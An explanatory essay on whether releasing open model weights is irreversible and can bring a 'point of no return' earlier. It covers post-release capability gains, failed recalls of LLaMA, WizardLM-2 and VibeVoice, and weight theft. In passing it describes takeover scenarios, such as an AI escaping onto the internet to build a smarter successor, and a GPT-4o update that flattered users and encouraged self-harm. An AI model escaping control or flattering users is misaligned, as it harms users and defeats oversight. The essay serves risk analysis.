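# Open-weight AI releases and the point of no return

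## How could an open release make the point of no return come earlier?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without asking the company. People can use a closed model only through an interface that its developer controls. For example, users of OpenAI's GPT-4 send it text over the internet and get text back, while the weights stay with OpenAI.

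Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect and alter an open model, and small firms can build on it without depending on a supplier who might cut them off. The case against publishing the most capable models is that the developer can't change, restrict or switch off the copies other people hold, as it could with a closed model. If it finds a fault, it can publish a better version and hope that people adopt it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

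A published model can change after its release. Users can fine-tune it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge notes. Users can also add scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. For example, a program might let a model run the code it has written, read the error message and try again. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, and it includes fine-tuning, scaffolding and simpler methods, such as a prompt that asks for step-by-step working. A latent capability is an ability that a given set of weights could show under some elicitation method, perhaps one that nobody has invented yet.

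Developers and regulators set capability thresholds to try to mark where a model's abilities become dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science background make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. A model needs stronger safeguards unless the developer's tests place it below the threshold.

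### The critical try and the point of no return

Two older ideas about AI catastrophe lie behind the argument about open weights. Neither began as a claim about publishing.

The first is the critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI system that is able to kill everyone. It is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure. When a bridge falls, inspectors find out why, and the next bridge is better. Yudkowsky argued that developers can learn a good deal this way from weaker systems that do no lasting harm when they go wrong, but that if a system able to kill everyone turns out to be misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), nobody gets to use the lesson. One of his examples of such a system is an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and build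 something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks.

So the critical try happens when a system is run. Elsewhere in his list, Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, so restraint by the leader only delays the danger. He also named an open-source collaborative, perhaps a year behind, among the parties who might overtake a careful leader. In his scenario, these followers still have to build their own systems. Published weights spare them the most expensive part, the initial training run, which few organisations can afford.

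An open release may also change who makes the critical try. Staff at a closed developer at least know when a model is new, and they can choose when to run it and what precautions to take. With an open model, the first person to combine the weights with the method that makes them dangerous could be someone outside the developer who doesn't know the combination is dangerous.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that people planning around AI risk should care less about the day an AI seizes power than about the point of no return, when they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That point may come years earlier. He gave three cases. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival groups will soon build and deploy their own, and there is too little time to talk them out of it. The outcome would already be fixed, though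 conquest might take years. In the second, weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown while safety research falls behind. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments and AI projects can no longer take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose their influence over several years rather than on one day.

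None of these cases involves open weights, but the one about a confined AI with rivals close behind is similar because the danger comes from what other people are about to do, and it is too late to stop them. In a later essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo tied the point of no return to advances in AI capability and suggested it could be the day someone deploys the dangerous system, the day its training ends, or years before that. The day a developer publishes the weights is another candidate.

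Any date for the point of no return depends on whose powers one counts. It may be very early if one counts only what governments and companies are likely to do, because the outcome was never in much doubt, and it is much later if one counts everything that a world with extraordinary political will could do. When a model's weights are released openly, the developer loses its last chance to keep the model out of the wrong hands. Other people can still guard the materials that a weapon needs, repair vulnerable software, or restrict the hardware that runs large models. A release is therefore always the point of no return for the developer, but it is one for everybody else only if those other measures fail.

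### The argument in five steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Release cannot be undone. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw every copy.
2. People can draw out latent capability later. New methods can make the same weights more capable than they were on release day.
3. Tests before release cover only the methods of their day.
4. Any one developer can release a model, without the agreement of the others.
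5. So the decisive, uncorrectable step may be a release that looked safe when the developer took it.

*OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a 2024 post by Vladimir Nesov on the forum LessWrong, gave an early and fairly complete version of this argument. OpenAI had just released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Nesov took this as evidence that a model of roughly GPT-4's level could improve a good deal through such training alone. Few outsiders could reproduce the method at the time. He considered what would happen if Meta released a larger model, Llama 4, before the method became cheap. The new model might look about as harmless as its predecessors, and Meta would base its decision to release it on that.

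In the discussion under the same post, Nesov wrote that independent evaluators would not change the decision, since they would test the model without applying o1-style training. A few months later, the know-how for that training would be public, and the model would cross thresholds that the evaluation had reported as uncrossed. Another participant added that reasoning was unlikely to be the last such gap. Evaluators might learn to include it and still miss what a later method, such as a better form of memory, would add.

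Nesov returned to the worry in an April 2025 LessWrong comment (listed under *All of Vladimir_Nesov's Comments + Replies*). He believed Meta had cancelled the model in question, so he judged that "irreversible proliferation of the still-unknown latent capabilities" was not yet imminent at that scale. The shortest version of the argument, posted on the forum the same year, is that a model's spread is immediately irreversible even though what people can elicit from it keeps changing. The supporting example was Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By early 2025, people could turn it into a reasoning model with about a thousand worked examples. Some in that debate concluded that limits on release should depend on the computing power used to train a model, not on its tested abilities.

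How much of this later ability is "in" the weights from the start is a matter of dispute, and a common measure helps to show what the dispute is about. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@400 of about 98%. Somebody who asks once will think the model can't solve the problem, but somebody who asks 400 times and can recognise a right answer will almost certainly get one. Nesov discussed a paper that found reasoning training raised pass@k for small k and lowered it for large k. If that finding holds, a model with long reasoning training might never do better than the model it was trained from does with somewhere between 50 and 400 attempts. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher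 on the forum, objected that OpenAI's o3 with 50 submissions beat the older o1 with 10,000 in competitive programming, which is hard to explain if training only makes existing ability more reliable.

The second premise holds on either view, because the model becomes more capable in ordinary use. The third premise is easier to challenge. A tester who samples thousands of answers before release can foresee much of the growth if later methods mostly make rare successes common, but not if they add abilities that no amount of sampling would have found.

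### Three dates

The argument is easier to judge if we separate three dates: the day of release, the day a dangerous use becomes possible, and the day someone attempts it. In everyday discussions of AI accidents, people tend to treat the last two as the same and overlook the first.

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model that scores 60 on a test of some dangerous skill, and the capability threshold is 100. New elicitation methods, which anyone can use, add 3 points a month, so the model reaches the threshold after (100 − 60) / 3 months, or a little over 13. Somebody attempts the dangerous use in month 20.

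| Month | Score with the best public methods | What a closed developer can do | What an open developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Withhold the model | Withhold the model |
| 6 | 78 | Restrict or withdraw it | Publish a warning |
| 12 | 96 | Restrict or withdraw it | Publish a warning |
| 14 | 102 | Withdraw it late, but before the attempt | Publish a warning |
| 20 | 120 | Too late to prevent the first attempt | Too late to prevent the first attempt |

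The closed developer can withdraw the model at any time in those 13 months and, in this case, for more than six months afterwards. The open developer's last chance to hold the model back was release day, when every test showed it 40 points below the line.

However, withdrawing a model only helps a developer who keeps testing it. One who retests every three months will measure 96 in month 12 and 105 in month 15, and by then will have been selling access to a dangerous model for about seven weeks. One who never retests is hardly better off than the open developer. A closed developer can correct a mistake, but only if somebody notices it and is willing to give up the revenue.

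The result in the example depends mostly on the steady gain of 3 points a month, and real progress may not be steady. Suppose the first month still brings 3 points, but each later month brings only 90% of the previous month's gain. The gains then add up to 3 / (1 − 0.9), or 30 points, so the model levels off at 90 and never becomes dangerous. If each month instead brings 95% of the previous gain, the total is 60 points, the ceiling is 120, and the model crosses the line in its twenty-second month. After three months the two models would score 68.1 and 68.6. No test is precise enough to tell those scores apart, and an open developer has to judge which path its model will follow even earlier, at month 0.

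Gains can also come in jumps. If a new training method arrived in month 9 and added 40 points, that would be closer to what Nesov feared than any gradual improvement, and nobody could have predicted it from the trend in earlier scores.

### Misuse and loss of control

Two kinds of danger can arise past the threshold. In misuse, a person wants to cause harm and the model helps, so a perfectly obedient model is no safer and may be worse. In loss of control, the AI acts on aims that nobody meant it to have, even though the people running it may mean well.

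With misuse, the gap between the second date and the third depends on how soon someone comes along who wants a catastrophe, knows that the model can now help, and is competent enough to carry out the rest of the plan. Few people meet that description, so the gap could be long. Most misuse also falls short of a critical try. A terrible attack with an engineered virus would leave survivors, who could tighten controls on the companies that make DNA to order. But they could not update the copies of the model already released, so every copy would remain as helpful to the next attacker as it was to the first.

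Loss of control doesn't require anyone to intend harm. The second and third dates may almost coincide, because anyone who runs the model for ordinary purposes after it becomes capable enough gives it the opportunity. But loss of control requires more of the model, which has to be misaligned as well as capable, and able to get its way against people and other AI systems that resist. Yudkowsky's concept of the critical try applies here in its full sense.

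Much research on keeping AI under control assumes an operator who wants to keep it and will put time and money into precautions. That assumption is unsafe for open weights, because anyone with the hardware can run the model. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The models of the time were too weak to achieve these goals, but the episode shows that at least one person was prepared to hand over control on purpose, which is both misuse and loss of control.

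Opinions differ on whether misuse or loss of control makes open release more dangerous. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander worries more about misuse, namely hacking and bioterrorism. He argues that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open models are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If the companies did find one, their aligned models would be about six months ahead of the open ones, which would leave that long to give warning and prepare a defence. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a 2026 LessWrong post, also counts loss of control among the dangers. It objects that nearly all the defences proposed in an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, assume that bad actors do not have the weights, whereas with an open model they have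 them from the first day.

Alexander's reply works only for loss of control, and only if the leading models are trustworthy. Six months of warning from an aligned AI is very valuable. The same warning is less valuable if it comes from a company that has noticed something odd in its own unaligned model, and the company might not disclose what it noticed.

### The disputed premises

Hardly anyone denies that the first premise holds for open models. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open weight models ever be safe*, observes that copies spread quickly after release, and nobody has proposed a way to collect them. Critics dispute the contrast with closed models. The programmer who writes as antirez argued in July 2026 that open weights are the mildest of the serious AI risks. In his view, a closed model is a few terabytes of data that one person with access and bad intentions can leak,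 with the same result as an open release. He also expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, during the testing of a new model. The point about leaks is sound, but it only narrows the difference between open and closed models, because a closed model may never leak.

On the second premise, everyone accepts that models improve after release, but people disagree about how much. Whether the improvement is enough to make a comfortably safe model dangerous is an empirical question. In the invented case above, the size of the improvement made the difference between a ceiling of 90 and a ceiling of 120.

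Developers can cite worst-case fine-tuning against the third premise. Before release, they try to make their own model as dangerous as an adversary could. This tests the model against the best methods available at the time but not against methods invented later, so the remaining disagreement is over how large a safety margin would cover those later methods.

The fourth premise is accurate as a description, since the Centre for Future Generations notes that each developer alone decides whether to release a model. Its consequences are less clear, because it supports two opposite conclusions. If one reckless release is enough for disaster, restraint by all the other developers achieves little, and each of them can say that its own model adds almost no danger to what is already public. This added danger is the marginal risk of a release, while the absolute risk is the total danger the model poses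 regardless of what else is available. But a long series of releases, each with a small marginal risk, can still raise the absolute risk substantially.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether these premises support the conclusion. They imply that on release day a developer may lose the power to correct a mistake, but not that everyone else loses it too. Everyone else would lose it only if the published model became dangerous before defences built with stronger closed models were ready, and if people could not recover from the harm it then made possible.

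## Can published weights be taken back?

Model weights are files, and anyone who downloads them has a complete copy. They can run it without the developer's permission or an internet connection.

Most developers publish on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models. Other people then post identical copies, called mirrors, at other addresses. Some compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Others fine-tune it and publish the result. People added 180 to 210 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's open model family, every day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. The total has since passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026)). Companies and individuals also keep copies on their own machines, where outsiders can't see them.

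Nobody knows how many people have a copy of a given model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 942 million downloads of Qwen models by March 2026, but this figure measures requests for files. A program that fetches the same model every night adds to the total each time. The count can also miss users, because a company can download a model once and run it for its whole staff, cloud providers keep their own copies, and other hosting sites are left out. A developer who wanted to recall a model would therefore have no list of people to contact. Each model derived from it also has its own owner, who would have to repeat any repair the developer made to the original.

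### What the developer gives up

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI listed four ways developers of closed models can limit misuse, and said that a developer who releases the weights loses these options "permanently".

| Power | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open model |
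|---|---|---|
| Detecting misuse | Can monitor requests for signs of an attack | Sees nothing that people do on their own machines |
| Controlling access | Can check who its customers are and ban some of them | Doesn't know who has a copy |
| Updating safeguards | Can change them for every user at once | Can publish a better version, which people may ignore |
| Withdrawing the model | Can switch it off | Can delete only its own copy |

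The loss is permanent because a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. A company that keeps a model closed this year can still open it next year.

Many users want weights that can't be taken back. AISI also considered it a benefit that providers can't alter or retire open models. A hospital that has spent months checking a model on its own records can keep using the same version for years, whatever happens to the company that made it.

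In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If outsiders had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have deleted its page and published a corrected version, but everyone who had already downloaded the faulty one could have kept it. The GPT-4o rollback stopped the harm from continuing, but it came too late for people the update had already harmed.

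### Three attempted recalls

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others, so there is no central computer to shut down. CyberScoop found the model easy to download through several such links.

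Meta tried to remove the copies it could find. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, it asserted copyright and asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down a project that gave people access to LLaMA. GitHub applied the request to the project and all the versions other users had made of it, 403 projects in total. This did not remove copies shared over BitTorrent or saved on people's hard drives. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), two US senators demanded an explanation from Meta in June, complaining that the model had become available to anyone in the world, with no oversight.

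Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers deleted a language model called WizardLM-2 a few hours after publishing it. They said they had "accidentally missed" a safety test, which Microsoft requires before any release, according to a report reposted on Slashdot. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The following week, 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that nobody could now remove it from the internet. At least one business, the hosting company OctoAI, also kept offering the model. OctoAI wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22b* that it had put the model online just before Microsoft withdrew it. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so somebody searching for WizardLM-2 might not have found it.

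Better evidence of how long copies last comes from VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into speech and can imitate a voice from a short recording. It was released on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft announced on its *VibeVoice* (2025) project page that it had found people using the tool in unintended ways and had removed the code. It also took down the weights of the largest version but still links to those of a smaller one.

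Volunteers almost immediately replaced what Microsoft had removed from VibeVoice. A programmer's note on PyPI (2025), a public software library, dates the deletion to 4 September and offers a backup of the code and models. Unofficial code for fine-tuning VibeVoice followed on 6 September. The company AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page offers the large version together with the code that Microsoft removed. *VibeVoice CoreAI* is a compressed build for Apple computers. In August 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, Hugging Face was hosting a copy made from another person's copy.

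In its first statement, preserved in the PyPI note, Microsoft promised to keep the project disabled until it was confident that nobody could misuse it. The current version omits that promise. Microsoft could not have kept the promise by withholding its own files, because other people were already distributing copies.

All three models were far too weak to cause a catastrophe, so hosting sites and governments had little reason to hunt down the copies. They would presumably try harder with a model that could help someone make a weapon. Simple arithmetic suggests how well they would have to do. If n people hold a copy and each deletes it with probability q, independently of the others, then

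chance that no copy survives = qⁿ.

If each holder has a 99% chance of complying with a recall, the chance of removing every copy is about 90% with 10 holders, 37% with 100, and roughly 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. One surviving copy is enough to supply everyone else again. A recall might therefore work in the first few minutes, before many people have the files. After that, even extraordinary cooperation isn't enough. The real odds are worse than these figures, which assume that people decide independently. In practice, news of a withdrawal prompts some of them to make backups, as it did with VibeVoice.

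### What can still be done after release

Publishing weights is irreversible in the sense that nobody can be sure of removing every copy, but this doesn't mean that everyone will always have equally easy access. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a model can become much harder to get when the main providers stop offering it, although existing copies still work.

**Removal by hosting sites** mostly affects casual users, who take whatever appears at the top of a search. If Hugging Face and GitHub both delete a model, many of these users will choose another. People who use BitTorrent or already have the weights are unaffected. The sites can recognise an exact copy automatically by comparing files, but a compressed or fine-tuned version is a different file, so somebody has to identify it by its behaviour or by a label that its owner may have changed.

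**The cost of hardware** excludes more people, at least from the largest models. The memory needed just to hold a model is roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. At 8 bits each, it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. This is one reason models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Compression reduces the memory a model needs, to about 336 gigabytes for R1 at 4 bits per weight. The withdrawn VibeVoice model is a 17.6-gigabyte download, but AEmotion Studio's software compresses it to run in about 8 gigabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary gaming card.

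People who can't afford the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model for them. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network cost $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developer's advertised price. It put the cost at about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, which got further. Hosting companies can watch for misuse and refuse customers, so they now have some of the control that the developer gave up. They have no control over a customer who rents bare machines and installs the model privately, or over a government or criminal group with its own machines.

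**Licences** matter to businesses that expect to be sued. A large firm will probably drop a model if its lawyers say the licence forbids the firm's use of it, but somebody planning a crime won't. Enforcement is weak between those extremes too. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly put to Chinese military use although the licence prohibited it. A permissive licence also takes away a developer's legal means of having copies removed. Meta could demand the removal of LLaMA because it had given nobody permission to share it. Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the material, and AEmotion Studio relies on that permission for its mirror.

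**Obsolescence** reduces ordinary use more than any of these, and nobody has to enforce it. Hugging Face (2026) reported that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. Lambert and Brand found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Meta's share of the text that open models processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. It reached zero partly because the data cover only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's Llama models were still the basis for about a tenth of the new derived models on Hugging Face.

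Obsolescence reduces some dangers more than others. If the worry is loss of control, fewer users means fewer chances for somebody to run a dangerous model by accident. Obsolescence helps much less against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can still use a model that few others run, including an old one that a new technique has made dangerous. Attackers would usually prefer a newer open model anyway, but in that case the old model is harmless only because a more dangerous one is available.

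None of these measures stops people who already have the weights, can pay for computing, and don't mind breaking the law. Whether that matters depends on how much harm such a small group could do. Making a voice-cloning tool inconvenient for most people may prevent most of the fraud committed with it, but a single competent group could do serious harm with an engineered virus.

### Stolen weights

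Closed weights can also be leaked. LLaMA was a restricted model until somebody leaked it, and within days it was in almost the same position as a model released on purpose. This supports the objection, made by antirez among others, that a single disloyal employee could make a closed model open. Once someone has stolen the weights, the owner can't be sure of recovering every copy.

However, a release is certain to make the weights public, while a theft may never happen. If it does, the thief may keep it secret. A foreign intelligence service, for example, has good reasons to keep a stolen model from rivals, so far fewer people would have it than after an open release. That makes an accident or attack by someone unknown less likely. But the developer might not know about the theft, and defenders would get no warning. If the thief does publish the weights, the owner can demand their removal,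 as Meta did, and no reputable company could lawfully sell access to them.

The risk of theft also accumulates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a closed model has a 5% chance of being stolen each year. Over three years the chance is about 14%. If five companies have models of similar ability, each with the same independent risk, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

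A careful company can't keep a dangerous ability secret for long just by protecting its own weights if several others have built something similar and protect theirs no better. It can reduce its own share of the risk by improving its security or destroying the weights of models it no longer needs, but neither option works for a model whose weights are already public.

Closed weights can be stolen, so they differ from open weights in how likely the developer is to lose control of them, and when. In the example, a closed model has an 86% chance of still being under its owner's control after three years, while an open model leaves its developer's control on release day.

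## How much more capable can a model become after its release?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can try to make the model more capable. Some methods leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, new tools, scaffolding or more computing time for each answer. Others change the weights, such as fine-tuning the model on a narrow subject, rewarding it for right answers, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation).

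### A common measure

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a much bigger achievement than ten extra points on a programming test, or a much smaller one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, would have to rise to give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, then

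compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Among techniques published up to 2023, most had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These are some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues:

| Technique | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step working | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
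| Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| LATS, scaffolding that lets a model search through possible steps | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times as much |
| A fine-tuned copy of the model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
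| Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Orca, a small model fine-tuned on explanations from larger ones | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The survey relied on other people's published results, and inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. The measure also becomes unreliable on tests where extra training compute barely helps. For Minerva, extrapolating from a few data points gave a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test, and 1.2 million with majority voting among the model's answers added. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high.

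Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for the methods of 2025 and 2026. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed ability level falls by a factor of about 44 to 60 each year. But that estimate compares new models with old ones, so it includes improvements in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Those improvements can't help a model that is already public.

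We can roughly convert between benchmark scores and training compute using a trend from the research group Epoch AI. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, at least for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations.

### Do the gains multiply?

Suppose a search tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 and a better prompt has a gain of 4. If the two gains multiplied, using both would improve the model as much as training it with 20 times the compute. On Epoch AI's trend, a gain of 5 adds 12 × log₁₀ 5, or 8.4 percentage points, and a gain of 4 adds 7.2. On a test with 1,000 questions, the tool would correct 84 wrong answers and the prompt 72. Together they would correct 156, the same number as 20 times the compute.

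This assumes that they correct different answers. If they overlap on 36 questions, the two together correct only 120, or 12 points. The combined gain is 10 points.

Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns usually diminish in this way, but had too little data to be sure. In one of their examples, developers added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, a programming system. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, although three of the techniques slightly lowered it. Minerva's voting procedure raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on a school mathematics test, but from 5 to 12 on a science test.

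Techniques can also depend on each other. *Hermes* (2026) used scaffolding that spreads a long piece of reasoning over several shorter sessions. A small Qwen model benefited from the extra room after training inside the scaffolding, but not after ordinary mathematics training. In such a case, two methods together may improve a model by more than the product of their separate gains. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to predict the total gain and concluded that existing data could not settle how techniques combine. It called for experiments, preferably on tests related to dangerous abilities.

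### Getting more from the same weights

**Prompts and tools** are the cheapest way to make a released model more capable. Once someone posts a good prompt, anyone can copy it for free. Tools can supply what the weights lack. For example, a model released in 2024 has no training data about a software flaw discovered in 2026, but it can use a search engine to read about it.

**Scaffolding** can greatly improve a model's performance on tasks with many steps. *Hermes* (2024), an unrelated project with the same name, used a chain of AI agents to control mobile phone networks. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, succeeded on two network-control tasks 5% of the time when simply asked to reason step by step, and 45% of the time with the full scaffolding. A smaller Llama with 70 billion weights went from 0% to 25%, so with scaffolding it beat the larger model without it. The researchers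 averaged only 20 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They had also written the prompts for GPT-4o, which reached 82.5%, and prompts written for Llama might have narrowed the gap.

AI models can now write the scaffolding instead of people. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had AI models write it for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing that model's weights. The best version greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's performance on 3,900 test questions. GPT-5.4-mini also gained from scaffolding it wrote for itself, but stronger models wrote much better scaffolding. If this holds for open models, an old open model can improve whenever a better model appears, even if the better model is closed.

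**More computing time per answer** lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts. A small version of AlphaCode that made a million attempts at each problem beat a version trained with about 100 times as much compute that made only 1,000. Programming suits this method because a computer can run each program and discard those that fail. Extra time helps less with factual questions, because reasoning for longer doesn't supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that extra time was less useful for such questions in tests of 14 reasoning models.

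### Changing the weights

**Fine-tuning on a narrow subject** is cheap but doesn't always work. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) gave six AI agents up to 24 hours to improve a model that handles images, sound and video, and tested them on eight tasks. In just over half of the 48 agent-task combinations, the average result was worse than the original model's, and the best agent improved the overall score by only 0.73 points. Gains on one task often came with losses on another. An attacker who wants help with only one kind of weapon might accept losses on unrelated tasks.

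**Distillation** fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger model, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. DeepSeek did this with the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion weights, using solutions from its own DeepSeek-R1. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, compares the result with Meta's version. The score rose from 10.0% to 50.4% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and from 25.3% to 49.0% on GPQA Diamond. It fell from 81.8% to 73.4% on a test of following instructions.

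A model trained only to imitate a stronger model usually remains less capable than it. Distillation brought NVIDIA's largest model close to R1, but the company needed another method to surpass R1.

That method was **reinforcement learning**. NVIDIA had the model attempt each problem 16 times, checked the answers, and adjusted the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 66.4% to 76.0%, passing R1's 71.5%. The training took about 140,000 H100 chip-hours, or roughly ten days on the 576 chips NVIDIA used. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $280,000. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but many companies and any government could.

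### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and several other institutions turned an ordinary open model into a reasoning model called s1-32B. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. They chose 1,000 questions from a pool of more than 50,000 and used one of Google's closed Gemini models to write a long worked solution to each. They then fine-tuned Qwen on these solutions, known as reasoning traces.

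The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The programmer Simon Willison estimated the cost at about $6, but at the $2 per chip-hour assumed above, it would be about $14. Neither figure includes the cost of preparing the traces or of earlier experiments.

The researchers also used a technique called budget forcing, described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), to control how long the model reasoned. If the model goes on too long, the software inserts the marker that ends its reasoning, and the model has to answer. To make the model reason longer, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work.

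| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, a set of mathematics problems | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on AIME, raising the score to 50.0% before budget forcing added the rest. The test has only 30 problems, so the full gain is nine more correct answers. On Epoch AI's trend, the 10.6 extra points on GPQA Diamond correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of about 8, well within the range Davidson and colleagues found for older techniques.

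A second version, s1.1, shows how much the teacher matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the team replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, keeping the same base model and number of examples. The score on GPQA Diamond rose to 63.6%, and the model solved 9 of the 15 problems on the first paper of AIME 2025, where s1 had solved 4. R1 came out four months after the Qwen model, so nobody could have used it as a teacher when Alibaba published the weights.

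A thousand examples may not be enough for other subjects. NVIDIA increased its programming data from 25,000 examples to 736,000, and *Llama-Nemotron* reports that performance was still improving at the largest size.

### Llama 3.1 405B, a year later

Nesov gave Llama 3.1 405B as an example on LessWrong, saying people could do to it what the Stanford group did to Qwen. No such method was public when Meta released the model in July 2024. DeepSeek published one in January 2025.

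The s1 experiment used a different, newer model, so it supports the example only indirectly. But two groups have since retrained the Llama weights.

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Nous Research made by fine-tuning the 405-billion-weight Llama on about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which included reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of that reasoning. The fine-tuning took a little over two weeks on 192 NVIDIA B200 chips (71,616 chip-hours).

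NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra also began as Llama 3.1 405B, but the company cut it to 253 billion weights and pretrained it further before training it to reason.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Hermes 4 405B | Llama-Nemotron Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 81.9% | 80.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| MATH500 | 66.2% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 70.6% | 76.0% |

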